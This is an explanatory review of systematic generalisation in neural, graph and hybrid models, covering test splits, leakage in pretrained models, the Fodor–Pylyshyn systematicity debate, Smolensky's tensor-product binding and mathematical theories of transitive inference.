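# Systematic generalisation from trained relations to untrained combinations in neural and hybrid models

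## Relations, combinations and how systematic generalisation is tested

Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that a learner has met only alone or in other combinations. Someone who understands "mother of" and "birthplace of", and knows the people involved, can work out "the birthplace of the mother of Ann" on first hearing the phrase. Artificial neural networks sometimes succeed at this and sometimes fail. Researchers have argued over what the failures mean since 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn claimed that such networks lack the systematicity of human thought. Many researchers call the same ability "compositional generalisation", mainly where the parts are words. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) gives the example of a model that has learned from blue rectangles and green triangles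 and should then be able to handle a blue triangle.

### A family of four

A relation is a way in which two or more things can stand to each other, such as "mother of" or "larger than". An atomic fact states one relation between two named entities. Take Ann, her mother Beth, Beth's father Carl, and Carl's mother Dora. With their birthplaces they give seven atomic facts:

- The mother of Ann is Beth.
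- The father of Beth is Carl.
- The mother of Carl is Dora.
- The birthplace of Ann is Leeds.
- The birthplace of Beth is York.
- The birthplace of Carl is Bath.
- The birthplace of Dora is Hull.

Each fact has roles, which are positions in a structure, and fillers, which occupy those positions. In the first fact, the roles are child and mother, and the fillers are Ann and Beth. Binding means representing which filler occupies which role. A model that stored "Ann", "Beth" and "mother of" without binding would represent the fact and its reverse, that the mother of Beth is Ann, in the same way. Li notes that pictures raise the same problem, since the features red, blue, triangle and square describe both a red triangle beside a blue square and a blue triangle beside a red square.

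Answering a two-hop question requires joining two atomic facts. For example, answering "What is the birthplace of the mother of Ann?" requires joining the first fact to the fifth. Beth is the bridge, the middle entity that the question doesn't name. If r₁ stands for the inner relation ("mother of"), r₂ for the outer one ("birthplace of") and e for the starting person, the answer is r₂(r₁(e)). The seven facts are enough to answer five two-hop questions and four longer ones.

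### Three ways to divide the questions

Researchers test a model by training it on some items and holding out others. The table shows three ways to do this with the family. All three keep the seven atomic facts in the training set.

| Question | Answer | Random | Held-out combination | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father of the mother of Ann | Carl | train | train | train |
| Mother of the father of Beth | Dora | train | train | train |
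| Birthplace of the father of Beth | Bath | train | train | train |
| Birthplace of the mother of Ann | York | train | test | train |
| Birthplace of the mother of Carl | Hull | test | test | train |
| Mother of the father of the mother of Ann | Dora | – | – | test |
| Birthplace of the father of the mother of Ann | Bath | – | – | test |
| Birthplace of the mother of the father of Beth | Hull | – | – | test |
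| Birthplace of the mother of the father of the mother of Ann | Hull | – | – | test |

The random split put Carl's question in the test set and left Ann's question, which has the same form, in training. A high score here would show that the model does more than recite its training items, but not whether it can combine relations in general or has only learned one routine for "birthplace of the mother of". Real data sets repeat such patterns across thousands of families, so a random split rarely removes a pattern from training altogether. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, using 239,357 computer-generated questions, largely about films and the people who made them. After a random split, the training set covered about 70 per cent of the question patterns in the test set. Random splits were nonetheless the usual test in language processing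 for decades. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) list many models that scored very well on random splits but turned out to rely on memorisation or simple heuristics.

A held-out combination is one that researchers leave out of training, although each of its parts appears there. In the table, the held-out combination is "birthplace of the mother of". Training still includes "mother of" as an inner relation, in the question about Ann's grandfather, and "birthplace of" as an outer relation, in the question about Beth's father. If no shortcut leads to the same answers, a high score on the held-out combination would show that the model can join relations in a pairing it has never met, which is systematic generalisation in the plainest sense.

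How new is new, though? Keysers and colleagues proposed a measure. They call the basic elements atoms and the ways of joining them compounds, and they look for splits in which the atoms are about equally common on both sides while the compounds differ as much as possible. If pₖ is the share of compound k in training and qₖ its share in the test set, the compound divergence is

1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9.

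Because the exponent on pₖ is small, the score depends more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it does. In the random split, the tested pairing makes up a quarter of the two-hop training questions, so if each pairing of relations in the family counts as one compound, the split scores 1 − 0.25^0.1, or about 0.13. The held-out split scores 1, the maximum.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as a combination. *COGS* (2020), a test in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas, withholds pairings of a word with a grammatical role from training. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) withholds pairings of facts. Its in-distribution (ID) test questions draw on the same pool of facts as the two-hop training questions, while its out-of-distribution (OOD) questions combine facts that appeared only individually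 in training. "Out-of-distribution" therefore means little unless the researcher specifies how the test items differ from the training items. The family table mixes two differences. The pairing "birthplace of the mother of" is new, and so is any use of Beth's birthplace as a second step, so a failure on Ann's question could come from either. A larger data set could separate them by training on the birthplace of the wife of Beth's husband, which would leave only the pairing new.

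A length split trains a model on short questions and tests it on long ones. A high score would show that the model can repeat a step more often than it did in training, but it would show little about new pairings, since every neighbouring pair of relations in the four longer questions already occurs in a two-hop question.

### New pairings, new people, longer chains

Studies of systematic generalisation often fail to distinguish abilities that a model can have separately. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) tests systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts, separately from productivity, the ability to generalise to longer or deeper structures than those in training. The two are harder to separate in practice. When Keysers and colleagues split their questions by output length, the compound divergence was only 0.18, against about 0.7 for the splits they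 built to maximise it. But the training outputs in those high-divergence splits were also shorter, averaging 73 to 84 per cent of the length of the test outputs, so length may explain some of any drop in accuracy.

Few-shot relational transfer means applying a known relation to new objects after seeing only a handful of examples with them. None of the splits in the table tests this, because all four people appear in training. For example, a model that has learned about many families might then read that the mother of Eve is Fay and that the birthplace of Fay is Ely, where Eve and Fay are both new to it. To give the birthplace of the mother of Eve, it has to fit new names into a structure it already has. A model might do this well by treating all names as interchangeable, and still fail on a pairing of relations that did not appear in training. A model that combines relations freely among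 familiar people may also fail with Eve, because it has formed too poor a representation of her.

### The models under test

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, the network receives an input such as "the mother of Ann is" and computes a probability for every possible answer. The loss measures how far the probability of the correct answer, Beth, falls short of 1. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the process repeats over many examples, often millions of times. Because the formula works only on numbers, each word or entity is represented by an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings. Training does not specifically select for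 reusable rules, because weights that amount to a table of memorised answers give an equally low loss on the training examples.

Today's large language models are built on the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets each position take in information from other positions, in proportions that depend on their content, and a small network then transforms each position separately. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last vector. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it predicts the next token over a very large body of text. A language model can answer a two-hop question by writing out the bridge first, or by latent reasoning, where the steps take place inside the layers and it writes only the answer.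 Layers run in a fixed order and normally have separate weights, so in latent reasoning the second fact has to be available in a layer above the one that retrieves the first.

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. In the family graph, the people and towns are nodes, and each atomic fact is an edge labelled with its relation. Every node starts with a vector. In each round, every node receives a message from each neighbour, computed from the neighbour's vector and the edge's label. The node then combines these messages with an operation that doesn't depend on their order, such as a sum or a maximum, and uses the result to update its own vector. After one round, Ann's vector can contain information about Beth, and after two rounds it can contain information about York. Every node uses the same update rule, so the network can run on a family that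 was not in its training data. Information travels at most one edge per round, so a longer chain needs more rounds.

A hybrid model joins a neural network to explicit symbolic machinery, or builds symbol-like binding into the network. In the first arrangement, a network might translate the question into the expression birthplace(mother(Ann)), and an ordinary program would then look up the two facts in turn. The program composes correctly by construction, so only the translation has to be learned. For the second arrangement, Li cites tensor products, which multiply a vector for a role by a vector for its filler, so that "Beth as mother" and "Beth as child" receive different representations. A hybrid's good score is stronger evidence about the whole system than about what a network learns unaided.

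### What makes a test fair

A test of systematic generalisation uses combinations that were absent from training but whose parts the model has learned. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) formalise this in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. An input is a tuple of components (c₁, …, c_K), such as a person, an inner relation and an outer relation. The training and test inputs must not overlap, and every value that a component can take must occur in training.

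Failure on a combination is evidence of a failure to compose only if the model knows the parts. A model that never learned where Beth was born cannot give the birthplace of Ann's mother, however well it composes. For this reason Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, report that their model still failed to compose when it answered 97 per cent of single-fact questions correctly. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, set a stricter criterion, that training must show every operation acting on every intermediate value it can receive. Their smallest example has eight logical sentences built from "if … then", negation and an operator that changes nothing. Four of them are enough for training because together they show "if … then" with all four pairs of truth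 values and the other two operators with both truth values. A simple program that memorises each operation and applies them in order then gets the remaining four right. The seven atomic facts meet the same criterion in the family example. Geiger and colleagues judged some earlier tests unfair by this standard, including one that expected networks to recognise De Morgan's laws (the rules for negating "and" and "or") without exposure to that kind of reasoning.

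Even when a learner knows the parts, the training data alone do not determine the right answer for a new combination. In *Relational Structural Causal Models*, Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) prove that for any model of the scenes a learner has seen, another model fits those scenes equally well but disagrees about an unseen one. Their example is a car that brakes for pedestrian signals. If no car in the training data responds to more than one signal, the rules "brake if any signal says walk" and "brake if an odd number of signals say walk" fit the data equally well. For a car with two signals, both on walk, the first rule gives an 80 per cent chance of braking and the second gives 20 per cent. Success on a held-out combination therefore always depends on some assumption, whether built in by the designer or acquired by the network in training.

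The combination's absence is easy to guarantee for a network trained from scratch on a list like the one above, but not for a model pretrained on web text. The text may contain the combination that the test withholds, which Xu and colleagues call combination leakage, and outsiders usually cannot check because they have no access to the training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler leak. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may answer "United States" because the actress and the country so often appear together, without retrieving 1984. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the questions in an earlier test set were open to shortcuts. For their own test, they kept only questions whose first and last entities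 never appeared in the same document in a stand-in collection of some 4.8 billion documents, which cut roughly 100,000 candidates to 7,232. The same problem arises with image models. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, examined a popular test of whether models that match pictures to captions bind attributes to the right objects. Only 1.2 per cent of its items were free of pairings that also occur in a public image collection standing in for the training data.

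Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, tested how much leakage can inflate a score, using the COGS sentences and T5, a language model pretrained on web text. COGS shows the word "hedgehog" only as a subject in training and tests it as an object, but the word surely appears as an object in T5's pretraining text. T5 scored 83 per cent with the original words and between 64 and 69 per cent when invented strings such as "bahufowu" replaced the withheld words. This drop is weaker evidence of leakage than it appears, because T5 did about as badly with the invented words in positions it had trained on, which suggests more trouble with unfamiliar words than with recombination. In a second version, which gave each withheld word a new embedding, T5 scored 79 per cent in familiar positions and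 37 per cent in new ones, a gap that is hard to explain by the words' unfamiliarity alone.

One response to leakage is to control the pretraining itself, as Karmim and colleagues do. Xu and colleagues instead hide no combinations. They show a language model every example of a mapping from four-letter strings to small grids of symbols, and ask for a program that reproduces it. Programs are scored out of 100. A short, correct program scores high, and one that merely lists the examples scores zero. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, scored 96 when each letter controlled one row of the grid and under 1 when each letter controlled four scattered cells. Leakage matters much less in this design, but the test measures how well a model can find a rule and write it down. A model might do that and still not apply the rule when it answers a question directly.

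## The argument that neural networks cannot be systematic, and the replies

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against the connectionist account, which holds that thinking arises from learned connection strengths in networks of simple units. They argued that even if a test showed that one network, trained on one set of examples, could handle new combinations, this would not explain why human thought is systematic. They defended the symbolic (or classical) account, which holds that thinking operates on structured symbols using rules that depend on that structure.

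Both sides assumed that the mind represents the world, but they disagreed about whether its representations have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two small machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape, so one rule covers "A and B", "C and D" and every other conjunction. The network has a node for "A and B" whose activity excites a node for A. Although the label "A and B" has parts, the node itself has none, and its connection to the node for A does not affect whether a node for "C and D" excites a node for C. In their view, spreading each node over hundreds of units would make no difference unless the parts of the resulting pattern also represented something.

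### The argument in premises

With Ann and Beth in place of the original example, the argument runs as follows.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Ann loves Beth can also think that Beth loves Ann, and this is no accident.
2. A theory of how the mind is built has to explain why this holds. Being compatible with it is not enough.
3. Symbolic structure explains it. If both thoughts consist of the same symbols under the same rules of combination, a mind that can form one can form the other.
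4. A network without symbolic structure does not explain it, because such a network could as easily represent one thought and not the other.
5. A network that has symbolic structure, and whose processes respond to that structure, implements a classical system.
6. Connectionism therefore either fails to explain systematicity or describes how brains carry out symbolic thinking. In the second case it is no rival to the symbolic account.

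Fodor and Pylyshyn support the premise that thought is systematic by pointing to how people know a language. A tourist with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that animals don't either, so if you can teach an animal to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, you can teach it to choose the reverse. Inference follows the same pattern. Anyone who concludes that John went to the store when told that he went with one other person, or with three others, will also conclude it when told that he went with two.

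An older argument for mental symbols began from productivity, the claim that people can in principle understand sentences of any length. Connectionists could deny this claim, since nobody ever understands more than a finite number of sentences. The newer argument, from systematicity, relies only on short sentences that everyone understands.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument rests mainly on a demand for an explanation. They grant that a designer could adopt a policy of adding a node for "Beth loves Ann" to every network that has one for "Ann loves Beth", but they ask what in nature would enforce that policy. A network without structured representations is in effect a list of nodes. Any list is possible, so a mind with seventy-four unrelated thoughts would be as normal as a systematic one. A connectionist whose network scores highly on held-out combinations therefore still has to explain what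 about the network, or its training, makes systematic behaviour the expected outcome.

Behaviour can help show whether a speaker combines word meanings by rule or has memorised whole sentences. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) recall an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence, while another knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them. The two behave identically on the 100 sentences. If both then learn a sentence that pairs a new name with a familiar predicate, the second speaker can immediately understand the name with the other nine predicates, while the first has learned only one more sentence. Machine-learning researchers now use a similar test when they evaluate models on held-out combinations.

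### Is human thought that systematic?

One reply disputes the argument's opening premise, that human thought is systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat this as obvious and offer little data for it, and some human abilities are plainly patchy. Marcus (2003), who otherwise sides with the symbolic account, describes one example in *Relations between Variables*. People pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly distorted the feedback at one or two locations. They corrected their aim near those locations but much less at locations further away, which suggests that they had learned about particular places and not a general rule for pointing.

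The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland noted that people, too, struggle with some grammatical sentences, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory, since people easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and they point out that more time or a pencil and paper often helps. This defence is reasonable, but anyone whose network fails only on long questions can use it too.

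Other connectionists doubted that a word contributes the same meaning in every context, which the symbolic explanation requires. "Coffee" suggests something different when the coffee is in a can, on a tree or in a man's hand. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer with the inference that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" changed its meaning between the premises, there would be no reason for the inference to be valid. Saying that the two meanings are similar doesn't help until someone specifies a kind of similarity that preserves validity.

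The best counter to this line of reply is that a theory must still explain whatever systematicity people have, and they seem to have a great deal for simple relations among familiar things. The reply does change the standard for a good model, however. If people are systematic only by degrees, a network with the same degrees and the same gaps would model them better than a perfectly systematic machine would.

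### Do symbols guarantee it?

Classical machines can also be unsystematic. For example, a program's grammar could have one list of names that may come before "loves" and another for names that may come after it, with Ann only on the first list and Beth only on the second. The program is classical by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition because it builds its sentences from symbols and applies its rules by their form. Yet it can produce "Ann loves Beth" but not "Beth loves Ann". Symbolic structure yields systematicity only with the further assumption that the same names can fill both roles.

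Fodor and Pylyshyn partly answer this by writing that a classical theory would have to "go out of its way" to produce such a gap, because two lists are more complicated than one. They also cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never pass through a stage in which noun phrases have one internal structure as subjects and another as objects. This makes systematicity the simplest outcome for a classical system, but not an inevitable one. If a strong default is enough of an explanation, connectionists may also appeal to one, provided they show that their networks tend towards systematic solutions under ordinary training.

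### Structure without a tape: Smolensky's tensor products

Chater and Oaksford (1990) were early critics of the claim that a network must either lack structure or implement a classical machine. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, they argued that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be what divided the two camps. The most fully developed attempt is Smolensky's (1990) *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, which he began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

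Smolensky represents each filler and each role by a vector, which a group of units can hold as its activity. He binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is the tensor product, written filler ⊗ role. He represents a whole structure by adding up the products for all its bindings.

Suppose Ann is (1, 2) and Beth is (3, 1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8), and the role of loved one is (0.8, −0.6). Each product is a grid of four numbers. The table gives each grid's top row, then its bottom row.

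| Sentence | Filler ⊗ lover | Filler ⊗ loved one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann loves Beth | (0.6, 0.8), (1.2, 1.6) | (2.4, −1.8), (0.8, −0.6) | (3, −1), (2, 1) |
| Beth loves Ann | (1.8, 2.4), (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6), (1.6, −1.2) | (2.6, 1.8), (2.2, −0.4) |

The two sentences get different codes. Adding the fillers without roles would give (4, 3) for both.

Unbinding recovers the filler of a role by multiplying each row of the sum by the role vector, number by number, and adding the products. For the lover in "Ann loves Beth", the top row gives 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for Ann. For the loved one, the rows give 3 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 3 and 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.6) = 1, so the result is (3, 1), the vector for Beth. For "Beth loves Ann", the same steps return Beth as the lover and Ann as the loved one.

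Recovery is exact here because the role vectors have length one and are at right angles: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. If the role of loved one were (1, 0) instead, the two roles would overlap by 0.6, and unbinding the lover would return Ann plus 0.6 of Beth, or (2.8, 2.6). Unbinding with (0, 1.25) would fix this, because its dot product is 1 with the lover role and 0 with the loved role. *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* explains that such a vector exists whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. Two-dimensional vectors allow only two independent roles, so a third, such as one for the relation "loves" itself, needs vectors with more dimensions to keep the fillers from interfering with one another. Nested structures also need more numbers. In "Carl thinks that Ann loves Beth", the whole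 grid becomes a filler, and binding it to a two-dimensional role takes eight numbers.

The scheme partly explains systematicity. "Beth loves Ann" uses the same four vectors and the same operation as "Ann loves Beth", so a system that uses the scheme needs nothing new to represent the reversed sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticise a different kind of scheme, in which a network might have one unit for Ann-as-lover and another for Ann-as-loved. Those two units have no more in common than any other two, and adding Eve would require a new unit for each role.

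Smolensky proposed that such vectors encode classical trees, the branching structures in which symbols combine. *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997) argues that this proposal still does not explain systematicity. One difficulty is whether the encoded symbols can cause anything. On a classical tape, the symbol for Ann is physically present whenever the sentence is, and can have effects. In the grid (3, −1), (2, 1), every number mixes Ann with Beth, and no unit or group of units holds Ann's vector. If the symbols have no effects, it is hard to see how they explain anything, but if they do have effects, the system starts to look classical. Smolensky accepts that symbols are often a useful description of what a network represents but denies that the network processes them by serial rules. He thinks it should instead balance many soft constraints in parallel,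 operating directly on the numbers. He also thinks a network that merely implemented a symbolic program would be faster and tolerate hardware faults better, but would be just as brittle as the program.

*Connectionist Languages of Thought* maintains that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that their conclusion survives the counterexamples of Smolensky and others. Tensor products also have a more practical limitation because, as Marcus points out, they represent bindings but do not by themselves carry out any operation on them. A network also does not have to use them. The example works because the vectors suited it, so it shows that a network can carry structure but not why one would come to do so. Researchers have since found codes of roughly this form inside trained language models, which makes the question of what training produces more pressing.

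### Eliminate, implement or combine

These disputes left three research programmes. Eliminative connectionists hope to explain thought without symbols and rules. Implementational connectionists accept symbolic processing and work out how networks of simple units could perform it. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not object to this second programme. A third group builds hybrid models. Li counts tensor products as hybrid models, and Smolensky too wanted them to do more than implement symbolic AI.

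It can be hard to tell whether a network is an alternative to a symbolic model or an implementation of one. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) puts the burden of proof on eliminative connectionists, who must show that a successful network differs from every reasonable symbolic model of the task, either in its predictions or in its intermediate states. In later work, he gives the example of a network that copies a four-digit binary number by connecting each input unit only to the matching output unit. A copying circuit in a digital chip is wired in essentially the same way, so a network that learned these connections would have acquired a rule.

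### Can learning supply it?

Perhaps minds become systematic because their experience is systematic. People meet the same individuals both as givers and as receivers, and a learner that exploits this regularity might become systematic without starting with symbols. By 1994 connectionists had proposed a series of trained models in answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether they met it.

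Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, proposed grading a learner's systematicity by how far its test sentences depart from its training sentences. A weakly systematic learner handles new sentences, but only if its training included every word in every position. A quasi-systematic learner also handles sentences inside other sentences, such as "Carl knows that Ann loves Beth", if the inner words appeared in the same positions in simple training sentences. A strongly systematic learner handles a word in a position it never occupied in training, for instance understanding "Mary" as an object after meeting it only as a subject. Hadley later added a semantic version, in which the learner must also assign the right meaning.

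The scale helps in interpreting newer tests. A model that has seen "mother of" as an inner relation and "birthplace of" as an outer one needs only weak systematicity to answer "the birthplace of the mother of Ann". The COGS sentences that use "hedgehog" as a subject in training and as an object in the test require strong systematicity. Hadley thought that people reach at least the strong level and that the networks of the time reached quasi-systematicity at best. In 1994 he examined six of them and concluded that probably none was strongly systematic. Other researchers soon reported strongly systematic networks, although one of these could not process embedded sentences. Li counts several systems from 1994 to 2000 as partial successes.

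Marcus went further and argued that the usual training method rules out one kind of generalisation. He used four examples, each an input with its output: 1010 → 1010, 0100 → 0100, 1110 → 1110 and 0000 → 0000. When then given 1111, people answer 1111, but the networks he trained generally output 1110.

The reason lies in backpropagation, the standard procedure for correcting a network's errors. It changes the weight of a connection from unit a to output unit j by

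Δw = η × (tⱼ − oⱼ) × oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) × xₐ,

where η is the learning rate, tⱼ the correct output, oⱼ the actual output and xₐ the activity of unit a. Connections from input units to the middle of the network obey a similar rule, also with the sending unit's activity as a factor. The fourth input digit is 0 in every example, so each change to its connections is something multiplied by 0, and they keep their random starting values. The fourth output unit, meanwhile, has only ever had 0 as its target, so training pushes it towards 0 whatever the other digits are. The formula for its weights contains nothing about the other three output units, so their success at copying does not carry over. The units do influence one another through the shared middle layer, but each output unit must still learn separately how to read that layer.

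A larger version of Marcus's network, with ten binary digits, learned to copy all 1,024 inputs when it was trained on all of them. When it was trained only on even numbers, whose last digit is 0, it failed on the odd ones, and neither adding hidden units nor changing the learning rate helped. A network that predicts the next word failed in the same way. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

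A network can also fail to generalise when it has already been trained on both values of a unit. Marcus trained a network to invert all sixteen four-digit inputs, turning each 0 into 1 and each 1 into 0, so that every unit took both values. He then taught it to copy, using only inputs that ended in 0, and it still could not copy 1111. This does not make the network irrational, because no copying example ended in 1 and the network extended that pattern, whereas people extend a different one.

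The result depends heavily on how the network encodes its input. If one unit represents the whole number by its activity level and has a single connection to the output, a few examples of copying bring the weight to 1, and the network can then copy any number. Marcus grants this, but notes that such a network cannot learn arbitrary pairings such as names and telephone numbers. A more promising reply is to give related words overlapping codes, so that a new word activates units already used in training. *Constituent similarity and systematicity* argues that assuming similar codes before learning does not explain systematicity in general and leaves the origin of the codes unexplained. Transformers escape part of the argument because they apply the same weights at every position in a text, which makes what they learn at one position available at the others, but a token that never appeared in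 training still enters through an untrained embedding.

One reply questions whether people generalise as freely as the argument assumes. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The infants then heard new syllables, and listened longer when the pattern changed, as in "wo fe fe", than when it stayed the same, as in "wo fe wo". Marcus concluded that the infants had extracted an abstract structure. McClelland and Plaut replied that infants could have produced these results by picking up statistical information, without abstract rules. If they are right, the experiment does not show that a network must acquire rules to match the infants.

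The reply that networks can learn to be systematic has also changed since the 1990s. Russin and colleagues argue that meta-learning, in which a network learns how to learn by training on many small tasks, can give it the tendency to generalise systematically that it otherwise lacks. They argue that pretraining a language model has a similar effect.

### What each side predicts

On the symbolic account, a network without structured representations should have gaps in its abilities that depend on its training data rather than on logical form. It might correctly give the birthplace of someone's mother but not their father's, and the gap should move when researchers change the training examples or the random starting weights. A network that succeeds throughout should contain reusable internal parts and operations that respond to them. The account is hard to refute with test scores alone, because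 its supporters can take failure as confirmation that the network lacks structure and success as a sign that it implements symbols. The result that would damage the account is broad, reliable success in a network whose internal states do not correspond to any reasonable symbolic procedure.

Eliminative connectionists should expect both people and networks to be more accurate on test items that closely resemble their training items, and to improve as their experience becomes more varied. If systematicity comes from learning, the same architecture should fail after one course of training and succeed after another, and this should hold for most random initialisations. Success in only one run out of ten would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism.

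Marcus's argument yields the most specific prediction. If separate units represent separate values and training adjusts each connection locally, practice with other values should never teach a network to copy an untrained one. A network with shared weights or built-in variables might learn to do so. Smolensky's account implies that roles and fillers should be recoverable from a network's activity, and that errors should increase as more bindings share the same units or as role vectors overlap. Neither factor should make a symbolic program confuse Ann with Beth. In a hybrid that passes a finished expression to an ordinary program, almost all mistakes should arise in translating the question, and adding another "mother of" to a correctly translated question should not reduce accuracy.

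## Mathematical theory: what a network infers about pairs it never saw

Marcus worked out from a learning rule what a network would do with a digit it had never seen. Researchers have since done the same for transitive inference, a task that involves a relation. The learner sees only neighbours in a hidden order (A ranks above B, B above C, C above D) and must then compare items it has never seen together, such as B and D. Young children, monkeys, rats, pigeons, fish and wasps can all do this. The task is much simpler than finding the birthplace of Ann's mother, because it has one relation and a yes-or-no answer. The held-out combinations are also easy, because training normally presents each pair in both orders. Every item therefore appears in both positions, and success requires only what Hadley called weak systematicity.

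### Ranks and lookup tables

Suppose a network receives a pair of items and outputs one number. Training pushes this output towards 1 if the first item ranks higher and towards −1 if the second does. The margin is the output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

An additive code gives each item a rank, r, and outputs the first item's rank minus the second's. To fit the training pairs exactly, the ranks must satisfy

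r(A) − r(B) = 1, r(B) − r(C) = 1, r(C) − r(D) = 1.

Adding the last two equations gives r(B) − r(D) = 2. Any additive code that fits the neighbours therefore puts B above D, with twice the margin of a trained pair. The equations don't fix where the scale starts, so 3, 2, 1, 0 fits as well as 10, 9, 8, 7. Training usually favours small weights, either through an explicit penalty or through the way the algorithm works. Of the ranks that fit, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 have the smallest sum of squares. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, proves that for any number of items, the smallest ranks that keep neighbours a fixed distance apart are evenly spaced and centred on zero.

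A conjunctive code instead stores a separate value for each pair, like a lookup table. Training on B–C and C–D changes the entries for those two pairs but leaves the entry for B–D at zero, so the output for B against D is 0, meaning no preference. Both codes fit the training data perfectly, so we cannot use the training data to distinguish them.

The additive code assigns each item a number, and "greater than" is transitive for numbers, so the code doesn't need a separate rule for transitivity. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, showed that this is enough for a broad range of standard learning models to pass the test. Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, got the same result from ordinary least squares, which has no built-in assumption about order or transitivity.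 The additive code also explains what psychologists call the symbolic distance effect, in which people and animals do better on pairs that lie further apart. The margin for A against D is 3, larger than for B against D. A learner that reasoned from A to B to C to D would do worse on distant pairs, because each extra step is another chance for error.

This partly provides the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, without a rule of inference. But it also applies transitivity to relations that aren't transitive. If A is the mother of B and B is the mother of C, a network trained in the same way on "mother of" would infer that A is the mother of C, when she is C's grandmother.

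The derivation also relies on each item having a single rank, whether it comes first or second in the pair. If a network receives the two items through separate units, each item has one value for each position, and the network adds the two values. Here is a set that fits all six training examples, counting both orders:

| Item | Value when first | Value when second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1.5 |
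| B | 0.5 | −3 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 |
| D | −1.5 | −1 |

For B against D it gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is wrong. The smallest values that fit the data restore the single scale and the margin of 2, so the correct answer in such a network depends on both the data and the preference for small weights. This preference is a concrete case of the assumption that Ejaz and Bareinboim proved is necessary for any success on unseen combinations.

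### A mixture of the two codes

Most networks fall between adding and looking up. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) use a kernel model to analyse the whole range. Their model passes each pair through a fixed layer of random units and trains only the final weights, which turn those units' activity into an output. Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of 1/c times the sum of the squared weights. The same mathematics describes full training in some very wide networks, and there is evidence that it approximates fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), where weights change little.

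The prediction of a kernel model is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples. Cheng and Lippl assume that no item resembles any other, so the similarity between two pairs can take only three values. It is κₛ if the pairs are identical, κₒ if they share one item in the same position, and κ_d if they share none. The conjunctivity factor is

α = 1 − 2(κₒ − κ_d)/(κₛ − κ_d).

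For example, if the three similarities are 1, 0.425 and 0, α is 0.15. At α = 0 the code is purely additive, and at α = 1 it is purely a lookup table, because sharing one item makes two pairs no more similar than sharing none. Networks with one hidden layer typically have an α between 0 and 0.3, or about 0.15 with ReLU units, a very common type.

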